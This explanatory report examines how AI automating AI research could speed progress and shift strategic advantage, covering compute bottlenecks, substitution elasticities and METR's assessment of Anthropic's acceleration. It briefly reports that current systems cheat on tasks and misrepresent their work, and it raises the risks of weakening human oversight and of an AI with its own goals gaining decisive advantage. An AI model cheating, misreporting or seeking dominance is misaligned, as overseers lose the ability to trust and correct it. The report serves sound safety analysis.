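# How much automated AI research speeds up progress and shifts strategic advantage, and what slower progress changes

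## What automated AI research is, and why it might shift power

Automated AI research, or AI R&D automation, is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development work that people used to do. The companies that build the most capable systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now use their own models for most of the programming and a growing share of the experimental work behind the next generation. If this makes AI improve faster, and if the leaders gain more from the extra speed than their rivals do, automation could change which companies and states hold power. Researchers disagree about nearly every step of this reasoning.

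### The work and who does it

Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers. In a training run, thousands of chips adjust those numbers over weeks or months until the network does well on its data and practice tasks. Research and development is the work before, during and after that run. Researchers come up with an idea, such as a new way for the network to learn from its mistakes, then write the code, test it on small models and usually drop the idea after reading the results. The few ideas that survive go into a large training run, which engineers watch for crashes and bugs. Evaluators then test what the finished model can do and whether it is safe to release.

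*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides AI research by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments running, fix bugs and assemble datasets. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides the work more finely, into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. These phases come from Epoch AI, a research group that found the standard American database of occupations far too coarse for tracking AI research.

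Engineering was the first part of AI research that models largely took over. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its programming tool Claude Code, the company's Claude models wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to its codebase. By May 2026 they wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Models have also become good at running experiments when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Claude Opus 4 made it three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026.

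Code is easy to count, but 80% of the code is much less than 80% of the research. On a broader scale, also from Epoch AI, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes that share as work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. Claude had some part in more than 90% of the research work and was fully autonomous in none of it, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Aditya Soni, Reuters, 2026). These are Anthropic's own measurements.

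OpenAI measures its use of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, by how long they run. In mid-August 2026, its research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human labour. Running time is a poor guide to useful output, and people still had to step in often. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. None of these figures measures the pace of AI progress itself. According to AP's (2026) account of an independent analysis, progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as a year earlier.

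The work left to people is mostly deciding which problems to work on, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach. High-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of what OpenAI's agents write. Models may be getting better at these decisions too. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 in 51% of comparisons, and from the best model of April 2026 in 64%. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the test can show improvement between models, but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

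### Compute, software and effective compute

AI improves for two reasons. Developers get more compute, meaning more or better chips for training, running and experimenting with AI systems. They also make software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods that get more capability from the same chips. Researchers often combine the two into one number, effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by software efficiency.

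If a developer has 100,000 chips and the efficiency of its current software is set at 1, its effective compute is 100,000 chips' worth. Chan and colleagues use estimates in which better software doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. That is 12 ÷ 4.5, or about 2.7, doublings a year, which raises efficiency to roughly 6.3. After a year, the same 100,000 chips can train a model that would have needed about 630,000 chips with the old software. If the developer also doubles its number of chips that year, its effective compute rises to 200,000 × 6.3, or nearly 1.3 million chips' worth, with about 2.7 of the doublings coming from software and one from hardware.

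The single number is convenient but a little misleading. The costs of training a model and of running a finished one (inference) need not fall together. The price of running a language model at a fixed level of ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because hardware got cheaper. Some software improvements also make a big difference only at scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when a developer has a lot of training compute. Multiplying hardware by software wrongly treats the two as independent in such cases.

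### The feedback loop

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing during the war, set out the best-known version of the idea of self-improving AI in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind" (quoted in Toner et al.). He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

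Good's argument doesn't consider that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Whether the process accelerates depends on whether the designers' ability grows faster than the difficulty of their task. Good also started from a machine that beats people at everything. Researchers now start the argument earlier, with systems that do only part of the work, and they focus more on a workforce than on a single brilliant machine. AI systems add to the labour available for AI research, that labour produces better AI systems, and these add more labour. When the loop runs without any human intervention, people often call it recursive self-improvement, a term that the *Technical primer* (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains for a general audience.

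Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI and Anthropic staff as well as academics, estimate how large the automated research workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced around 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, about a researcher's working day. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's models. It also counts researchers rather than how much they would get done, and millions of automated researchers would duplicate one another's work and wait for the same chips to run their experiments.

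Better software would enlarge this workforce without any new chips. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems did all of the research, even the present rate of efficiency gains would multiply the number of these systems a hundredfold within months or years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. In current usage, an intelligence explosion is an acceleration of this kind that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. If it comes from software progress alone, with the stock of chips fixed, it is called a software intelligence explosion.

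Milder feedback is common in technology. For example, better chips run better tools for designing chips. Toner and colleagues note that some observers see AI research tools as a similar kind of improvement, comparable to the change from paper to spreadsheets, while others see the first stages of the intelligence explosion Good described. The two groups disagree about how much of the researcher's work AI will take over. A chip-design program speeds up one part of an engineer's job without replacing the engineer, whereas AI systems may come to do every part of an AI researcher's job.

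Software is also only one route by which AI could speed up its own improvement, and the routes differ greatly in how long they take to complete one turn:

- In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms or training methods, and the developer puts the improved system to work on the next problem almost at once. A full training run can take three months or more, but developers can also keep improving a model they have already trained, so a turn lasts anything from days to several months.
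- In the chip-design loop, AI systems help to design better chips, as Google's AlphaChip already does. A manufacturer then has to make and test the chips and a data centre has to install them, and a turn takes a year or more.
- In the chip-production loop, AI systems and robots help to build more chip factories, along with the machines and power supplies that the factories need. A new factory alone takes several years.

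Automation might shorten the hardware loops as well, but they are slow for now, which is why most of the recent argument is about software. The difference also matters politically, because chip factories are hard to hide, while a company that speeds up its research on chips it already owns may give few outward signs of it. Toner and colleagues warn of "major strategic surprise" because an enormous acceleration could go on in secret inside a company until the resulting systems began to act in the outside world.

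### Takeoff speed, lead and decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom connected the loop to power in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and much of the vocabulary is his. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly matching human experts to far exceeding them. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes, hours or days. Many scenarios that people now call fast are moderate on his scale.

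One developer's or state's lead over another can be measured in time or in capability. Takeoff speed matters for power because it determines how large a capability gap a given lead in time represents. Suppose two developers each multiply their effective compute by 6.3 a year, with the follower on the same path six months behind. The leader then has about 2.5 times the follower's effective compute. If both went ten times as fast, the same 2.5-fold lead would amount to only about eighteen days. Saying that one country is six months ahead of another therefore means little unless we know how fast both are moving.

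A decisive strategic advantage, again Bostrom's term, is a superiority large enough for one actor to dominate all others if it chose to. An actor can therefore have the advantage without using it. Bostrom compared this to the position of the United States from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons and may have had such an advantage, or been able to get one, but did not take control of the world. The actor could be a state, a company or, in the case that most concerned Bostrom, an AI system pursuing its own goals.

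Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could turn a state's modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. They argue that the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another work only while no party can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. But they add that rivals may acquire the same capabilities soon afterwards, and that gains in capability could even improve stability in fields where defence has the advantage over attack. They also say superhuman AI might not speed up other technologies much, because physical experiments and supply chains take time however clever the designer.

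Automated research therefore shifts power only if several conditions hold, and any one could fail while the others held. Does faster research work speed up AI progress, when experiments still need chips and training runs still take months? Does that progress speed up research further, or does the effect fade as discoveries become harder? Does the speed-up widen the lead of whoever has it first, or can followers copy fast enough to keep up? Does a lead in AI give its owner power over others? Each of these questions changes if progress slows, whether because chips or data run short, methods reach a limit, or governments and companies deliberately hold development back. At a slower pace, it is also unclear whether automated research would still matter much, whether it could start to speed itself up at all, whether followers would use the time to catch up, and whether a small lead would count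 for less, or for more because its owner had longer to use it.

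## How faster research work turns into faster AI progress

Making AI researchers ten times faster would not make AI progress ten times faster, because research also requires chips to run experiments. People can rarely tell whether an idea for improving a language model works until they have trained a model with it and measured the result, and designing the experiment faster doesn't make the chips run faster. A team that goes from one good idea a week to ten needs to run ten times as many experiments or find a better way to choose among its ideas.

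Most of the computing that goes into a new model happens before the final training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final runs for released models took only about 10% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were about 23% and 12%. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and models that were never released. Compute also costs more than staff. Of Anthropic's roughly $9.7 billion in expenses in 2025, Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion to research compute and $2.7 billion to running models for customers, which leaves at most $2.9 billion for salaries and everything else.

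### A formula for research output

Economists describe this kind of dependence with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Here the inputs are labour, which includes the work of both people and AI systems, and experiment compute. The output is the amount of research done in a given time. All three start at 1, their present level. The simplest version is the Cobb-Douglas function:

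research output = labour^a × compute^(1 − a)

The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters compared with compute. If they matter equally, a is 0.5 and research output is proportional to the square root of each. Ten times the labour with the same compute then gives √10, or about 3.2, times as much research. Increasing both tenfold would give ten times as much.

Cobb-Douglas is optimistic in one respect. It lets labour make up for missing chips without limit, so that a millionfold increase in labour would always give a thousandfold increase in research. A more general formula makes this adjustable through the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other:

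research output = [a × labour^ρ + (1 − a) × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and extra labour can raise output a lot even when chips are short. Below 1 they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1, and ten times the labour gives 1 ÷ (0.5/10 + 0.5), or about 1.8, times the research. With unlimited labour, the first term in the brackets falls to zero and output levels off at 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 times the original. As σ approaches 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions and extra labour adds nothing.

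Research output with compute fixed and equal shares (present output = 1):

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

Whether σ is 0.71 or 1 makes little difference for a tenfold increase in labour, but it changes the result by a factor of more than six for a thousandfold increase. We can therefore infer little from a modest speed-up today about what millions of automated researchers could do.

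AI progress speeds up less than research does, because part of it comes from larger training runs, and better research does not speed up the supply of chips for them, at least in the short run. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calculates the effect from labour uplift, which is how many times faster staff would have to work without AI to get as much done as they do with it. With a labour exponent of 0.55, an uplift of 4 gives about 2.15 times the research. If two-thirds of AI progress comes from research and one-third from larger training runs, overall progress is 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 5.3. By the same calculation, a tenfold uplift gives about 2.7 times the progress.

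These exponents are guesses. Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, and over that range an uplift of 4 speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1.

In practice, compute also grows, and Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, estimates that it triples each year. On the same formula, that growth alone raises research input about 1.6-fold a year. But automated researchers use chips that could have run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes a statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. If a company took half the chips away from experiments to get its tenfold labour, the Cobb-Douglas gain would fall from 3.2 to about 2.2.

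### Can more thought replace experiments?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies, based on how the companies respond to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company will buy much more compute per researcher if it can easily replace people with chips, but not if it needs the two in fixed proportions. In their model, σ is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that AI did none of the research labour in that period.

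The baseline model gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and labor of 2.58. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, so the two look like good substitutes.

The alternative model counts experiments rather than chips. As the largest models grow, a test at close to full size needs more compute, so a company whose chips and models both grow tenfold can run no more of these tests than before. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could pay for, which is research compute divided by training compute. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would make researchers and frontier experiments almost perfect complements. The result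 flips because models grew faster than chips got cheaper, which raised the price of a frontier experiment faster than wages rose. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as buyers do when they can't replace something.

Whether a software intelligence explosion is plausible depends on which model is used. If σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu find that an explosion is possible, depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits how much research even unlimited AI labour could do. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next so much easier that a constant number of human researchers would eventually have caused one on their own, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. More efficient software does not remove this limit in the alternative model, because it raises the standard for a frontier model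 by as much as it increases what the research chips can do.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they divided each company's training compute by three, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu's later figures show the opposite pattern, with three to nine times as much money going to other research and development compute as to final training runs. A wrong ratio would not affect the baseline if it stayed constant. But a constant ratio also means that every company could run the same number of frontier experiments every year, so the alternative model has no variation in that input. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make its result badly wrong. The baseline estimate also fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, which would make the inputs complements rather than substitutes.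 With equal shares, a σ of 0.89 would still let research speed up more than 300-fold. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Much of the dispute is about whether results from small experiments hold for large models. If they do, a company can test many more ideas on the same chips, and the baseline model is more accurate. Researchers already use results from very small models to predict how larger ones will perform. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds another argument. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run has fallen. If these experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, and it hasn't. This is good evidence against the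 most rigid version of the alternative model, though it doesn't show how far experiments can shrink before their results stop holding for large models.

Other evidence suggests that small tests do miss something. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others in which software progress made training frontier-scale models about 2.5 times as efficient each year, but training small models only 1.5 times. Some of the most valuable improvements would therefore look unimpressive in a small test. But the gap may have arisen because developers expected to build large models and looked for methods that suit them. With chips in short supply, they might have looked for different methods.

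Sceptics also borrow values of σ from other industries. A well-known estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which would cap the speed-up of AI software at about six times, and economic estimates in general imply caps of between 2 and 100 times. Forethought distrusts these estimates, partly because the studies cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas automation could change it by a factor of many thousands. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that replacing typical colleagues with people as good as the company's best would speed up progress sixfold. Abundant labour could also get more out of the same chips, because AI systems could stop failing experiments early, design each one to answer more questions, and optimise code that people never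 had time to look at. Forethought's best guess is that σ is between about 0.83 and 1, which would mean that compute holds progress back only in the later stages of an explosion. But that guess is based on conversations and judgement about what abundant labour could do, and is no better measured than the estimates it replaces.

An experiment could do more to settle the matter than further argument. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure how much progress each team makes. As cheaper alternatives, they suggest using AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists say that the evidence that compute or anything else is a bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they can't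 rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Tasks that resist automation

So far, we have treated labour as a single quantity that AI multiplies by ten, but research consists of many tasks, and AI doesn't speed them all up equally. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that the gain in any field depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

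Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, covers the simplest case. If a fraction f of the work goes S times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole goes 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S) times faster. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies this law to science. For example, if a project takes 100 hours, AI can't help with 10 of them, and it does the other 90 hours' work ten times faster, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 hours, a speed-up of 5.3. If AI is a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 hours, a speed-up of 9.2. Even an infinitely fast AI leaves the 10 human hours, so the speed-up can never exceed 10. These speed-ups apply only to labour, and if compute is fixed and labour and compute have equal shares, a tenfold gain in labour becomes a 3.2-fold gain in research.

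Automating more tasks to cut the human share from 10% to 1% would raise the ceiling on the speedup from 10 to 100. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which better technology both gets more research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If each doubling of the technology halved that share, it would also double Amdahl's ceiling. Whether the share will keep falling at that pace is an empirical question. Chan and colleagues point to a theoretical result that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could set off an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They also say that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

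Some evidence suggests that the proportions of different research tasks are less fixed than Amdahl's law assumes. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa points out that if researchers had spent half their time coding and needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would have at most doubled the code they produced. He concludes that σ between coding and other research tasks is probably at least 0.5, and that each researcher gets perhaps 2.5 times as much done. AI-written code may be longer, but even if it takes 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job, a rough figure from an earlier trial, output still rose more than fourfold. Kwa's argument is weaker if much of the extra code is barely useful, or if people write it because coding has become fun.

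A similar limit can appear inside the AI system itself. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each take half the compute, and that AI finds improvements to only one of them. Cutting that process's compute tenfold reduces the total to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Even eliminating the process entirely would only double efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such cases to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can help improve the other process. They expect the biggest gains where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of network, where checking an idea takes far more. Some of the improvements that are easy to check are also limited in size. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity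 can be made at most twice as fast.

### Training runs and other work that must happen in order

A full training run takes three months or more, and a faster research team still has to wait for it. Suppose a company spends nine months on research and then three months on training. If the research went ten times faster, the cycle would shrink from 12 months to 3.9, a speed-up of about three times. If the research took no time, the cycle would still take three months, a speed-up of four times.

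According to Epoch AI, the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects this growth to end around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. A rival who started later, with better chips and methods, could overtake them.

Developers can avoid the wait by improving an existing model, through further training on practice tasks or better tools, or by using efficiency gains to shorten the next full run. At the 6.3-fold annual gain in training efficiency described earlier, a model that took three months to train could take about two weeks a year later on the same chips. But a developer who uses the gain to train faster can't also use it to train a more capable model. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence of how much slow processes such as full training runs would limit progress, and say it is unclear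 how far developers can take either method.

Training is the most visible case of a wider problem. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that much of research has to happen in sequence. Some calculations within an experiment must wait for earlier ones, and researchers need the experiment's result before they can plan the next. With more chips, they can run more experiments at once, but they need faster chips or better methods to finish each one sooner. In his example, engineers can't double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many join the team, because they have to find, build and test each improvement.

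AI speeds up progress more if it makes research labour faster than if it only makes it more plentiful. The 4-fold uplift in Redwood Research's calculation means that each staff member works four times faster. Hiring four times as many people at the old speed would help much less, because many steps would still have to happen in order. Automation offers some of both, because a company can run an AI system faster than a person thinks and can also run a million copies of it.

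Trammell's way around this problem is better technology for dividing up research and combining the results. Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents coordinate on one project, are an early example. Copies of an AI system should be easier to organise than people, because they start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs directly. But they also share biases, so a hundred copies of one excellent researcher may get stuck where two different researchers would not. Trammell expects a large one-off gain from switching to AI researchers, after which progress may depend on how fast coordination methods improve. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to find the size at which extra agents stop helping.

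### Human review

People also spend time checking AI systems' work. If a person needs half an hour to review a task that would have taken a colleague eight hours, they can approve 16 such tasks in a working day, however fast the AI systems produce them. Amdahl's law therefore applies to review as it does to the other parts of the work that stay at human speed.

Companies can get round this limit by checking only a sample of the work, by giving the checking to other AI systems, or by supervising whole projects instead of single steps. The last is already happening at Anthropic, where Claude led about a quarter of the research work by August 2026. Chan and colleagues describe that work as loosely supervised, which suggests that people now give each piece less attention. We can't tell from that description how many hours people still spend on review or how many mistakes now get through.

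Those mistakes matter for speed as well as safety. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done, and that nobody yet knows how to rely on AI systems to oversee other AI systems. If a false result slips through, later experiments may build on it, and the company loses the time it saved. Kwa has a smaller version of this worry: when coding gets fast enough, researchers may no longer have time to read any of the code, which could then grow more bloated. A company can cut back on checking at any time, whereas it can't simply decide to finish a three-month training run sooner. Chan and colleagues warn that as people take a smaller part in the research, they could lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice when something has gone wrong.

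## How much AI has sped up AI development so far

The most detailed measurement of the speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI caused most of the increase. Google DeepMind's own index showed no significant speed-up, while some Anthropic employees say AI makes them twelve times as productive. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because some measure how much researchers get done and others measure how fast the models improve.

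### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

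The main public figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number so that researchers can compare models of very different ability. On that index, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 150 in November 2025, a gain of roughly 14 points a year. At 1.9 times that rate, the best model would gain about 27 points a year.

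METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make in one year the progress that used to take about two. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. That range matters more than the confidence interval because its lower end is close to no speed-up. Overall, METR puts the speed-up at about 2 times, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

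When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, which would make its speed-up look larger than it is. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so that their scores reflect real ability less accurately. METR did not settle which is right, so the lower figure may be more accurate even for Anthropic.

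The evidence also depends heavily on models that the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone would also fit a single large jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a one-off jump less plausible. But one year is a short time to distinguish a jump from a lasting change of pace.

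The index has weaknesses too. Models are getting closer to answering nearly every question on Anthropic's benchmarks correctly, and once they do, their scores can't improve much. The scale also has no natural unit, so "twice as fast" assumes that going from 150 to 160 is as big an improvement as going from 130 to 140. The benchmarks consist mostly of well-specified tasks with clear answers, and METR is unsure how well gains on these carry over to messier work.

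### How much of the increase is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the company would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably had more influence in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

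A similar acceleration has happened before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. METR found that the length of tasks AI systems can complete began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. At the time, models wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code, so automated research can't explain the acceleration. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

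A doubling on a capability index therefore doesn't show what caused it, because a new training method can produce the same curve as a faster research workforce. However, METR's comparison period falls almost entirely after the 2024 acceleration. The new pace is about twice that of an already fast period, so the speed-up can't be just a recovery from slow years.

METR needed evidence from inside Anthropic to attribute the increase to AI. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions, which Anthropic described as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can see that capability scores rose faster, but they can't check METR's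 reasons for attributing this to AI. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Full publication might not have settled the question either. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remain very uncertain how to combine it. METR's independence is also open to question. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between improving capabilities and safety. One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR adds that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. In METR's favour, Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

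### Anthropic's own threshold

The difference between 1.8 and 2.1 matters despite the uncertainty because Anthropic uses a doubling as the test for one of its safety thresholds. Under the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, progress counts as dramatically accelerated if it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI automating the work rather than from more compute or other inputs.

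Anthropic's statements about the speed-up moved closer to a doubling during 2026. In April, it said the effect of AI was "well short" of a sustained doubling and that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. Its public risk report in August described a marked speed-up that had not reached a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite about the speed-up being below 2. The private version's central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

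METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But METR thinks Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. None of these estimates is precise enough to show whether it had already done so, because the error in each is far larger than the difference that would decide it.

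### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the pace of progress to the labour uplift needed to produce it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The calculation has three steps:

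1. If training compute grows no faster than before, software progress must more than double for effective compute to grow twice as fast. For example, if software normally provides two-thirds of the growth, it has to go 2.5 times as fast, because 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. If it provides half, it has to go three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.
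2. In a Cobb-Douglas function with equal shares for labour and experiment compute, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in software progress. Squaring 2 and 3 gives an uplift of 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each further improvement takes more work. The human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to add more and more labour just to keep up the new pace. After several months at that pace, Cotra guesses that the uplift needed is about 10.

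Cotra compares this uplift to putting every Anthropic researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside, so that they read, think, talk and type ten times faster. She notes that the result fits informal reports from Anthropic staff that the internal models give them an uplift of about 12.

Working backwards makes small errors much larger. If software progress is 2.5 times as fast, a labour exponent of 0.7 rather than 0.5 implies an uplift of only 3.7, while an exponent of 0.3 implies 21. Redwood Research considers both exponents somewhat plausible. The starting figure matters just as much. If progress has sped up by a factor of 1.4, as METR found across all developers, software has to go only 1.6 times as fast, and the uplift needed is about 2.6. Cotra considers an uplift substantially above or below 10 plausible. The direction of the effect isn't in doubt, but METR's data aren't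 enough to distinguish an uplift of 3 from one of 10.

### More chips for experiments

Cotra's second step assumes that the speed-up comes from labour alone. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips. If each researcher can test ten ideas instead of one, extra experiments become much more valuable.

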